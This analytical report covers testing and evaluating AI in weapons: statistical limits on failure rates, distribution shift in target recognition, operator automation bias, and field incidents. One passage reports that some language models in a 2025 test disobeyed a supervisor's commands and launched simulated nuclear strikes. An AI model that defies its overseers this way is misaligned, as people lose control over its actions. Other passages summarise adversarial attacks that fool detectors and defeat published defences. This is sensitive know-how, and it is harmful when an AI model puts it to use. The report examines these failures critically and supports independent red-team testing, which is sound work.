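The saving depends on the figure of 20,000 being right. If the retrained network resembles its predecessor less than the experts thought, and the earlier experience is worth only 5,000 encounters, the limit doubles to 1 in 5,000. Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers have no convincing measure of how similar two programs are. In another of their examples, observers who need an even chance that a system will last a million hours, but will test it for only a thousand, must in effect already believe it has that chance before testing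 begins.

A developer's past successes are weaker evidence that its next weapon will work than they may seem. If all we know about a company's method is that it has succeeded on all of n projects, the probability that it will succeed on the next is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Five successes out of five give 6/7, or 86%. That might be a good reason to choose a supplier, but it leaves a one in seven chance that the supplier's next weapon will not meet its requirement.

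The Bayesian method makes people state their assumptions. A programme that claims a low failure rate after 500 flights relies on some prior belief, whether or not it has stated one. If it states the belief as a number of equivalent trials, a reviewer can ask where the number came from and recalculate the limit with a smaller one. Littlewood and Strigini expect a good record and a long test without failures to support a stronger claim together than either would alone, though not dramatically stronger.

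### Proofs about neural networks

Formal verification relies on proof instead of a sample of trials. In *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018) give the example of proving that a weapon cannot fire while its turret is rotating. If the proof is sound and describes the weapon accurately, running trials as well would not make the conclusion more certain.

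The proofs for image networks described earlier use a program to check that no small change in brightness alters a picture's label. One method pushes the whole range of possible brightness values through the network layer by layer. Suppose one pixel's brightness, x, is between 0.4 and 0.6, another's, y, is between 0.1 and 0.3, and a unit in the first layer computes 2x − y. Its output must lie between 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. The program passes this range to the next layer and repeats the process until it reaches the final scores. If the lowest possible score for "other" is above the highest possible score for "armoured", no brightness change within the range can make the network label a bus "armoured".

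The ranges tend to become too wide. If a later unit subtracts one copy of x from another, the true answer is always 0, but a program that has kept only the range 0.4 to 0.6 for each copy will report a range of −0.2 to 0.2. After many layers, the program may be unable to prove a property that is true. Exact methods avoid this by considering the on and off cases of each unit separately. A network with 300 of these units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Algorithms rule out most of them without checking each one, but the work still grows quickly with the size of the network.

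Besides size, Haugh and colleagues list two other limits on formal methods: some desired properties cannot be assured this way, and any change to the system may invalidate the proof. Retraining the drone's network therefore means repeating the proofs, although a computer can do this without any flights. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler of NASA argue that formal verification is manageable only when engineers design the system for it from the start. A team that wants proofs would have to choose a smaller or simpler network, which might be less accurate.

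Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof applies to a formal model of a product and its surroundings, not to the product in the real world. If an enemy hangs a net over a tank, for example, the image changes in ways that a proof about brightness does not cover.

Testers also need sampling to draw conclusions about pictures in general. Suppose a program proves, for each of 1,000 independently chosen pictures, that small changes in brightness cannot alter the label. The 3 ÷ n rule then gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the share of similar pictures whose labels such changes could alter.

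## Controlled experiments on models and their operators

A limit such as 3 ÷ n holds only for pictures like the ones in the test. To measure how a model performs on other pictures, researchers train it under one set of conditions and test it under another, keeping everything else the same. In recent target-recognition experiments of this kind, accuracy fell sharply, and the original test score was a poor predictor of the drop.

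Civilian researchers showed several years ago that models can do worse on new data. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing networks scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it than on the original test set, although their ranking hardly changed. In 2021 Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published WILDS, ten datasets with larger differences between training and test data, such as a change of hospital or satellite pictures from later years. Models again did markedly worse under the new conditions.

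D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained networks that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. The networks scored about the same on held-out pictures but differed much more on distorted ones. The researchers called this underspecification, because training can produce any of many networks that score equally well on the held-out test. A team that trains ten networks for the hypothetical drone and keeps the one with the highest held-out score may therefore have chosen the one that performs worst in snow.

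### Networks that recognise the background

Synthetic aperture radar builds pictures of the ground from radar echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. For more than 25 years, researchers have compared recognition methods on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten types of military vehicle. Modern networks score about 99% on it.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested how much a network's accuracy on the MSTAR radar images depends on the vehicles in them. Shaya blanked out the central 96 × 96 pixels of every 128 × 128 image, in both training and testing, which left only a narrow frame of ground. The network still identified the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Researchers had warned since 2004 that MSTAR's training and test images share the same background, so this part of the study confirmed a known problem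 using a newer network.

Shaya then used ATRNet-STAR, a much larger dataset with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. Shaya trained the network on two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested it on a factory, a town and woodland. Random guessing among the 40 types would give an accuracy of 2.5%.

| What the network sees | Accuracy in the training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
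|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

In the new scenes the network did better without the background, so the background was causing some of its errors. But removing the background recovered only 8 of the 74 points lost. This may be partly because the "vehicle only" images kept a square 80 pixels wide, while a typical vehicle filled about 45, so some ground remained around it. The vehicles' appearance probably also changed between scenes in some other way that the experiment does not identify.

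Pretraining a network on about 180,000 radar images did not solve the problem. The pretrained network matched the first network's 99.1% on whole MSTAR images, but with the vehicle removed it scored 79.2%, compared with 73.3% for the first network. Two models can therefore have the same benchmark accuracy while one depends more on the background. Shaya recommends publishing background-only and vehicle-only scores beside every accuracy figure, which takes two extra training runs, a small addition for a weapons programme. An independent test set recorded on the same range as the training images would not expose this reliance on the background.

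Accuracy also depended on the angle of view. Shaya trained networks on 230 images of each vehicle type and tested them on images from angles absent from the training set. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help, because each angle then had fewer images. A larger training set might have improved accuracy.

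Armies usually have good data on most vehicles and poor data on a few, often the enemy's newest. To imitate this, Shaya trained the network on images of 30 vehicle types at the test angle and images of the other ten only from 45 degrees away. Accuracy on those ten was 9.0%. When none of the 40 types had images at the test angle, accuracy had been 22.4%, so adding data on some vehicles made recognition of the others worse. The network labelled 89.5% of the images of the ten types as one of the other 30, compared with 75% expected from random labelling. It seems to have learned that any image from the test angle must show one of the types it was trained on at that angle.

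Adding pictures of enemy tanks from directly above, without adding lorries from the same angle, could therefore make the drone label more civilian lorries as tanks. Because a radar system's viewing angle is known, Shaya suggests sending an image to an analyst when no reference picture was taken from a close enough angle. A drone without a data link could hold fire instead.

### Military vehicles and drones on camera

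Developers who have few military images often start from a network trained on civilian ones. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works. The researchers, from European research institutes and arms companies, ran eight families of public detectors on 3,316 frames of tanks, howitzers, cars and people filmed in France and Norway. The footage is private, so no public model can have trained on it.

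The best detector had an average precision of almost 30%. Average precision combines precision and recall over all thresholds and counts a detection only if the box overlaps the object closely enough, so a score of 30% does not mean that the detector missed 70% of vehicles. The result is still poor for an easy version of the task, in which the researchers had merged tanks, lorries and cars into one "vehicle" class so that no detector had to distinguish a tank from a bus.

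Further training on drone footage of Chinese cities improved results on the aerial videos but worsened them on the ground videos. The two views are hard to compare because all the aerial footage came from France and all the ground footage came from Norway, where there was snow. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still crucial.

Infrared cameras respond to heat, so they are attractive for finding small drones at night. Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, trained seven versions of a popular detector on different combinations of three public datasets. Even the best version missed more than 40% of the drones. It missed more when the drone was very small, when the background was a cluttered town, and during thermal crossover, when a drone is about as warm as the background.

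The choice of training data mattered more than the generation or size of the network. A team with a fixed budget therefore has reason to pay for another month of filming before a newer model. Lenhard and colleagues also found timestamps, crosshairs and watermarks in many public recordings. A network could learn to rely on these marks, as networks used the ground in the radar images, but the marks would be absent or different in footage from a weapon's own camera.

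These results were for single frames. A weapon that tracks an object across many frames may detect a drone it missed at first.

### When the scores stop meaning what they did

A network that is well calibrated in a forest may be overconfident in the desert. For example, the share of vehicles scoring above a drone's firing threshold that are unarmoured, and therefore wrong targets, might rise from 10% in the forest to 40% in the desert even if the threshold stays the same.

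Engineers can correct overconfidence by rescaling a model's confidence scores, using held-out data to set the scale. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) tested this and several other methods on increasingly distorted pictures in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* Calibration worsened with every method as the distortions grew, and good calibration on ordinary pictures did not usually carry over to distorted ones. Averaging the outputs of several separately trained networks worked best on the distorted pictures, but it multiplies the computing a small drone must do.

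A drop in accuracy would matter less if the model's confidence scores also dropped, because the drone would then hold fire. Shaya's experiment with missing vehicles does not show whether they do, because Shaya calls the wrong names "confident" but counted only the labels. A test for a weapon should record both labels and scores, and report how many wrong targets scored above the firing threshold in each condition.

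### Training on synthetic pictures

Synthetic images can help when training data is missing. Vehicle detectors for aerial images do worse in regions missing from their training data. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, used generative AI to make labelled images that resemble a new region. Adding these images improved average precision by 4 to 23% compared with training only on the original region. The method uses information about the new region, and an army may have little before it fights there.

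According to *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026), networks trained on simulated radar images generalise poorly to real ones. Slow, faithful simulators cannot produce enough variety to cover what real radars record, and fast, simplified ones produce images unlike any real measurement. The paper presents a simulator meant to be both fast and representative.

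*Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (2026) reports that rendering software and real thermal sensors differ in how heat spreads, how the camera compresses bright and dark areas, and electronic noise. Researchers have several statistical measures of this gap. A small gap is encouraging, but the measures compare images, and a weapons tester needs to compare decisions. The direct test is to train one network on synthetic images and another on real ones, then run both on real images that neither has seen. Even if the network trained on synthetic images does as well on ordinary vehicles, the test doesn't show how it would do on an enemy vehicle that nobody has photographed, which is the case the synthetic images were made for.

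### Deliberate deception

An enemy can look for the change in appearance that most reduces a model's accuracy, so average accuracy under random smoke or snow is a poor measure of how the model will perform against that enemy.

Researchers first produced such failures by altering digital images, where they control every pixel. In the real world, distance, lighting and camera angle interfere. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) tested this with altered road signs. A detector missed the signs in more than 85% of video frames indoors and in 63.5% to 72.5% outdoors. A second detector, which the alteration was not designed to fool, missed one of the signs in 85.9% of frames indoors but only 40.2% outdoors. Because the effect partly carried over to another network, keeping a weapon's network secret gives limited protection.

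Defences have a poor record against attackers who know how they work. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference and defeated six completely and one partly. Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past thirteen more, whose inventors had tried to test them against informed attackers. These experiments show that a defence's inventors are the wrong people to test it. A programme that adds a defence to its drone should have a separate team try to beat it, with full knowledge of how it works. The experiments are old and used ordinary image networks, so they do not measure how well current military defences work.

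Smith, Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, propose such a team for high-consequence systems generally. Its members would look at attempts to evade detection and at the files and data links around the model. An intruder who can change the stored firing threshold does not need to deceive the network. Smith and colleagues also want the team's members to be independent of the developers and protected from career damage if they find a problem.

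### Language models in military decisions

Militaries are also adopting language models for planning and intelligence work. Most experiments on these models study their advice to commanders, and the results do not transfer to a network that labels vehicles.

Consistency is the easiest property to measure. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put each of its questions about nuclear crises and arms control to eight models five times and collected about 380,000 answers. On questions about escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. In 24%, it chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

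Some of this variation comes from the set-up, because the researchers shuffled the order of the options each time and used a setting that makes a model pick at random among likely answers. A headquarters could reduce the randomness to get more consistent advice, but the advice would not be any better founded. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most consistent model on these questions, also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

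The models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. They had no answers from human experts for comparison. The language of the question may also matter. They cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which found that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

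In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 war games. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and only once. No model chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, though the scenarios with and without deadlines also differed in other ways.

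The difference from Jensen and colleagues, who found nuclear use in under 2% of answers, is partly due to counting by game instead of by answer. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a game counts if a model uses nuclear weapons in any turn. At 2% a turn, a model would use them in about 28% of games. The rest of the gap presumably reflects differences in the models, the scenarios and the task. Payne's models were playing to win, and a model may choose actions as a leader in a game that it would not recommend as an adviser. Neither figure predicts how often a real staff officer would receive such advice.

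*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is closer to real combat, with 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945. Nine models recommended a course of action in each. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, complying with the law of war in 92% of the situations that tested compliance. The small model Llama-3.2-3B did worst, at 31%, and compressing it to run on less memory cut its compliance to 7.5%. Without compression, the small models took around 30 seconds to decide, exceeding the five-second limit for tactical use.

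Even the best model's score for decision quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.84 to 0.74 when the researchers removed 40% of the intelligence it was given, and to 0.48 when they replaced 40% with contradictory reports. Models tended to pick one version of events and ignore the conflict. Asking them to reason step by step before answering raised legal compliance by 3.8 points on average.

Language models did the scoring, using checklists written by military lawyers. In a check on 27 scenarios, judges using the checklists agreed with human experts 89% of the time on average. But the judges were three of the nine models being tested, including the one that ranked first. Different judges would probably still find large gaps between big and small models, but they might rank the top models differently.

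The pattern of errors is consistent with another benchmark, *ARMOR 2025* (2026), in which models were more reliable at spotting facts, such as signs of hostile intent, than at weighing proportionality under uncertainty. This supports using a language model to remind a commander that a hospital is near the target, but not letting the model decide whether the attack is worth the risk to the hospital.

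These benchmarks don't measure whether a model invents facts. *WARBENCH* tests how a model responds when given a false report. A model that adds a tank column nobody saw to its summary of fifty intelligence reports would be more dangerous, because the commander would have no contradictory report to notice. Testers could measure this by having people trace each claim in a summary back to the source reports.

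The compression result is the most relevant to weapons themselves, since a drone that ran a language model on board would need a small one. A report of disobedience would matter more than one of bad advice, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 test of 12 models in which some disobeyed a supervisor's commands and launched simulated nuclear strikes. All these models are text systems that acted in written scenarios, and developers have since released newer ones. A team that wants a language model to direct drones would have to test the version it plans to use while it is connected to the drones.

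### Operators and automated advice

Many weapons leave the final decision to a person, in the hope that the person will catch the machine's mistakes. Psychologists call it automation bias when people follow a machine's wrong advice, and algorithm aversion when they reject its correct advice.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) measured both among 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet had ten tries at identifying an aircraft as friendly or hostile, with seven or ten seconds per try. In most tries, the cadet then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The comparison group was 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who had done the same task for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023).

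In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%, counting trials where the advice was right. The estimates for trials with wrong advice, adjusted for differences between the groups, are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The researchers suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the gap, but they did not test this, and the cadets took the survey three years after the public.

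There is reason to doubt the figures for rejecting right advice, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public, which suggest a much bigger problem than automation bias. The researchers describe counting only advice that contradicted a person's first answer. But 236 cadets had five easy trials each, four ninths of them with AI advice, which makes about 524 trials. The cadet total is 516, roughly every easy trial with AI advice, whether or not the advice contradicted the first answer. If so, many of the "rejections" came from people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

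Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when Kahn and colleagues described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. The researchers interpret this as well-calibrated trust, but the advice was wrong about half the time in both cases, so the description did not indicate how accurate the advice was. An officer who relies more on a system because it is described as extensively tested depends on those tests resembling the mission.

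The experiment may also understate over-reliance. Kahn and colleagues note that earlier research found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Cadets who saw ten pictures each, with advice that was often wrong, had no time to grow complacent, but an operator may stop checking after watching a system identify 500 vehicles correctly.

Results depend heavily on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they knew little about. The evidence of bias was much weaker where experts did tasks close to their real jobs. This is encouraging for trained crews, and a reason not to apply results from online workers to soldiers.

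Experts can also rely too heavily on autonomous systems. In an experiment reported in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), five domain experts accepted a small autonomous drone's wrong decision and believed that a person was in the scene when nobody was. Explanations of the drones' decisions made over-reliance worse, which is a problem for rules that require explainable systems. In *Developing AI Trust*, Razin and Alexander (2024) report that people often trust a system merely because it gives an explanation, without examining the explanation. If a drone highlights the part of an image that led it to classify an object as a tank, testers should check whether operators catch more of its errors with the highlighting than without it.

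### CaTE's work with soldiers

Researchers at CaTE, the Pentagon-funded centre whose guidebook covers lethal autonomous weapons, also study soldiers using real equipment. In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues describe collecting measures of trust from more than 80 soldiers during table-top games, mock battles, simulations and engineering trials. They wrote a questionnaire specifically about trust in AI weapons. They also filmed soldiers using the systems in a live exercise, then recreated it in a virtual environment with the same terrain, controllers and systems.

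The virtual copy is the most promising part, because researchers can repeat it while changing one thing, such as the weapon's error rate. Mezzacappa and colleagues focus on how they gathered the data and do not report whether the soldiers' trust matched the weapons' reliability. A questionnaire alone could not establish that, so researchers need to compare the soldiers' answers with the weapon's measured performance in the same conditions.

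Razin and Alexander add that testers should not aim for the highest possible trust. Vendors gain from maximum trust, while an army needs soldiers to doubt the weapon in the situations where it fails.

### Why the model's accuracy is not the team's

Suppose an operator working alone identifies 80% of vehicles correctly and a model identifies 90%, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 vehicles, both are right about 720 and both are wrong about 20. The operator alone is right about 80, and the model alone about 180. The team's result depends on what happens to those last two groups:

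team accuracy = share where both are right + share where only the operator is right × chance of rejecting the wrong advice + share where only the model is right × chance of accepting the right advice

| Model's accuracy | Right corrections the operator accepts | Wrong advice the operator follows | Team's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 10% | 88.2% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 92.2% |
| 95% | 50% | 50% | 87.5% |

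In the first row, a sceptical operator makes the team worse than the model alone. In the second row, the operator accepts far more advice, good and bad, and the team beats the model. In the third row, the developers have halved the model's errors, but the operator now accepts half of all contrary advice regardless of its quality. This team does worse than the first, despite having a better model.

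The benefit shrinks further when the operator and the model make errors on the same vehicles. If smoke causes errors in both, for example, the operator might also get 80 of the 90% model's 100 mistakes wrong. The second row's 92.2% then drops to 89.8%, so adding the operator doesn't improve on the model alone. Operators help most when they use information the model lacks, such as a radio report that a bus convoy is on the road.

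None of these figures follows from the model's accuracy, so testers have to give the model to operators and count the errors they make together. They have to count missed tanks separately from wrongful engagements, since an operator might reduce one and increase the other. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) presents a scale for rating how well developers understand an AI system's trustworthiness. At the scale's top level, measures of performance must include what users achieve with the system on their own task.

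For the drone that attacks without further approval, the equivalent person is the commander who decides where to launch it. An experiment could show commanders the drone's test results and a series of proposed missions, some of them unsuitable, and count how many unsuitable ones they approve.

### From the laboratory to combat

In a laboratory, researchers can change one thing and leave the rest alone. When they blanked out the vehicle, they showed directly that a network was recognising the ground. Nobody could have learned this from combat footage, because the ground and the vehicle always appear together there.

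These percentages cannot be applied to a weapon. The 22.8% error rate in the radar experiment covers 40 civilian vehicle models and includes cases where one make of van was mistaken for another. Such mistakes would make no difference for a drone that only separates armoured vehicles from the rest, so in this respect the laboratory task is harder than the real one. It is easier in other respects, because the vehicles stood in the open and nobody was trying to hide them. There is no general way to tell which effect is larger, so a laboratory error rate is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the rate in war.

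The gap between experiments and real use is probably wider for operators than for models. The West Point cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1% of a course for taking part. They were not tired or afraid, and their mistakes could not kill anyone. The experiment also could not detect failures to act when a system gives no warning, which may be the more common error for an operator watching several drones. Stress might make operators rely on the machine more or distrust it more, and these studies don't show which.

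Laboratory findings are more useful for deciding what to test in the field. Given the radar results, testers should film the same vehicles on new ground and fly the drone over the training ground without the vehicles to see whether it still reports tanks. Based on the cadet study, they could add wrong labels to an exercise without warning the operators. If the operators accept most of those labels, human approval should not count as a safeguard in the weapon's assurance case.

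## What trials, exercises and combat have shown

In March 2003, the crew of an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait fired at a target that their computer had misclassified, killing two British airmen. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to act on the computer's classification. The Patriot's software used handwritten rules instead of machine learning, but few later cases have such a full public record.

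### The Patriot losses

The airmen were flying a Royal Air Force Tornado back to base after a mission over Iraq. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's radar display showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code, and got no reply. The track now met all the software's criteria for a hostile missile, so the crew fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

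Engineers had based the Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles on the many such missiles available worldwide, which made the criteria broad enough to fit a jet descending to land. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and nobody had loaded the unencrypted identification codes that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's encrypted identification system had passed a check before engine start but later failed, probably because it lost power, which the cockpit did not display. If the crew had waited to fire, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed, but the US Army trained Patriot crews to engage early and trust the system.

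On 2 April two Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). This time the system had mistaken an aircraft for a ballistic missile, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary. In a third incident a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy battery.

The Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. The two wrongful engagements amount to about one per 20,000 sorties, but they were two of the eleven engagements that the board describes. The supply-road example has the same problem, with civilian lorries in place of friendly aircraft. To rule out an error rate of one in 20,000, testers would have needed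 about 60,000 independent passes by friendly aircraft without a mistake. Even that may be too few, because each aircraft could pass several batteries, and the board put the number of possible observations in the millions.

Testers could not have measured so low a rate in advance, but they could have found most of the causes of the Tornado's loss:

| Cause | A test that could have exposed it |
|---|---|
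| Classification criteria too broad | Run recorded flight paths of friendly aircraft through the software |
| Identification equipment failed without warning | Cut its power on the ground and watch the cockpit display; repeat the code check after take-off |
| Battery short of communications and codes | Hold an exercise with only the equipment that has arrived |
| Crews trained on generic threats | Run drills in which most alarms are false |

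The Defense Science Board writes that the encrypted identification system had already performed poorly in many training exercises, and that it "remains puzzled" why this never led to a robust fix. More trials would not have helped with that fault, because the people who saw the results either could not or did not act on them.

The board recommended more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training. But the battery that shot down the Tornado had lost its best source of information from beyond its own radar.

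### Target recognition outside the test set

Anyone with access to the Patriot's criteria could have seen that they were too broad. A neural network has no such list, so the same kind of fault appears only when someone tests the network on new data. In 2021 the US Air Force ran such a test on an experimental network for detecting missiles on the ground. Defense One reported that December that the network had been trained on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an angle. The Air Force then gave it data from a different sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead. Major General Daniel Simpson said the network was right perhaps 25% of the time, while its confidence was about 90%.

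The size of the drop is plausible, since Shaya's radar experiments also found steep losses when the viewing angle changed. The false confidence matters more for a weapon, because many of those wrong answers would have passed a drone's firing threshold of 0.9. The test worked, because the Air Force found the fault before anyone relied on the network. But the public account is a general's remarks, which don't include the number of images or the share of false alarms, so the 25% figure illustrates the problem but isn't a general estimate for target recognition.

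The best-known figures from soldiers' use are for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by using AI to find objects in drone video. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven's algorithms did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in snow. The Pentagon has since changed the models and added language models to the system, so these figures are out of date.

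Bloomberg's figures are hard to interpret, even as a description of 2024. "Correctly identified a tank 60% of the time" could mean recall, the share of real tanks that the software found, or precision, the share of objects it labelled as tanks that were tanks. A commander would need the precision to know how many targets on the list were something else, such as buses. Bloomberg also did not give the developers' own test score, so the figures compare the software with soldiers but cannot show whether it did worse in the field than in the laboratory. The most useful finding is that the software performed worse in snow. An independent test set with separate results for each kind of weather would have revealed this before deployment, and the Pentagon's later testing manual makes such a test possible.

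### Boats and drones that failed in 2025

Tests have also exposed failures other than recognition errors. In July 2025, during a US Navy test off California, an autonomous boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix the software, a second boat hit it, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters reported that August that the boats were made by Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. In a test some weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the sea. A person familiar with both incidents blamed human error and software faults, including communication failures between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from another supplier.

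The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen boats running software from Anduril, a US arms company, had failed and stopped in the water during a Navy exercise in May. In August a test of the company's Anvil drone, which rams other drones, started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. Anduril replied that such failures are a normal part of developing weapons.

That defence is partly right, since a company that reported no faults would probably be testing too gently. But some of these faults should have been found at an earlier stage. Engineers can connect two suppliers' software on a bench, interrupt the messages between them and check that the motor stops, without putting a captain at risk. The fire is weak evidence about the drone's software, since a mechanical fault can start one just as easily.

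These reports are evidence about integration. None concerns a model that mistook one target for another, and a perfect target recogniser on any of the boats would not have prevented the collision or the capsizing.

### A fighter flown by learned controllers

The X-62A is an F-16 fighter modified so that experimental software can fly it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used it to test controllers trained for air combat by reinforcement learning in simulators. They first flew the aircraft in December 2022, and in September 2023 they flew it in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles an hour.

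Test teams built up to the dogfights in stages, starting with simulated opponents, then flying defensive manoeuvres against a real F-16, and then offensive ones. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A and could switch the learned controller off, and the aircraft itself limited what the experimental software could do. According to DARPA, the pilots never had to use the switch during the dogfights. The teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, sometimes between one flight and the next.

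The 21 flights are good evidence that engineers can safely test a learned controller in the air when a simpler system and a person stand ready to take over. They also show that a controller trained in simulation can work on a real aircraft, although DARPA's team noticed some differences from the simulated results. They are much weaker evidence of reliability. Even if there had been no takeovers and the software had stayed the same throughout, the true rate of takeovers could still be as high as about 13% per flight.

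The controllers also had an easier task than a weapon that searches for targets. They faced one aircraft, already identified as the opponent, and nobody fired a live weapon. DARPA did not publish how many dogfights the software won. The hypothetical drone could not use the same safeguard, because it has no cockpit for a safety pilot and may have no radio link.

### Automatic terminal guidance in Ukraine

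Ukrainian crews steer most small attack drones by video, and the link often fails near the target because jamming or hills block the signal. Terminal guidance partly solves this: the operator marks a vehicle on the screen, and software tracks it and steers the drone for the last part of the flight. Under the US directive, these drones are semi-autonomous as long as the tracker stays on that vehicle.

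The most widely quoted result comes from a March 2025 report for CSIS by Kateryna Bondar, who wrote that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful engagements from 10–20% to about 70–80%. Crews would then need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The second claim is not independent support for the first, because it follows from it by arithmetic:

average drones per hit = 1 ÷ chance that each drone hits

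At a 12% success rate, one success takes about eight flights on average, and at 75% it takes 1.3. Bondar drew on interviews in Ukraine and did not say how many flights the percentages were based on.

Other estimates imply a smaller gain. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence research institute, wrote in February 2025 that 60 to 80% of Ukrainian video-guided drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the operator's skill. A success rate of 70–80% would be about two to four times the 20–40% that did reach them, compared with roughly four to eight times on Bondar's figures. Reaching a target is also a looser standard than damaging it, and they added that most of the drones that struck armoured vehicles failed to destroy them.

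A large benefit is still likely, since the software removes the most common cause of late failures and both sides in the war have paid to install it. The size of the benefit is uncertain because better crews may receive the new drones first and save them for clear targets in good weather. An army could measure the benefit by randomly assigning guided and unguided drones to the same crews and counting every launch, including drones lost before the operator marked a target.

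Even if the 80% hit rate were reliable, it would be of little use for estimating wrongful engagements, because it measures whether a drone hits what the operator selected, not whether the selection was right. It could also include strikes on the wrong target. If the tracker switches to an ambulance, a crew with no video might record the explosion as a success. Ukrainian units often watch strikes with a second drone, so recordings that show such switches may exist, but nobody has published a rate of switched targets.

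### AI-supported targeting in the war on Iran

The United States began an air and missile campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026, and its forces used AI on a large scale, mainly to help people choose targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources, helped to identify top-priority targets and choose weapons for them. The system, made by the software company Palantir, included Claude, a language model from Anthropic. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations.

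This system is decision support rather than an autonomous weapon because a person can reject a proposed target. The difference matters for testing because a decision-support system's failures include errors by the people who review its output. The difference may be smaller in practice than on paper. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

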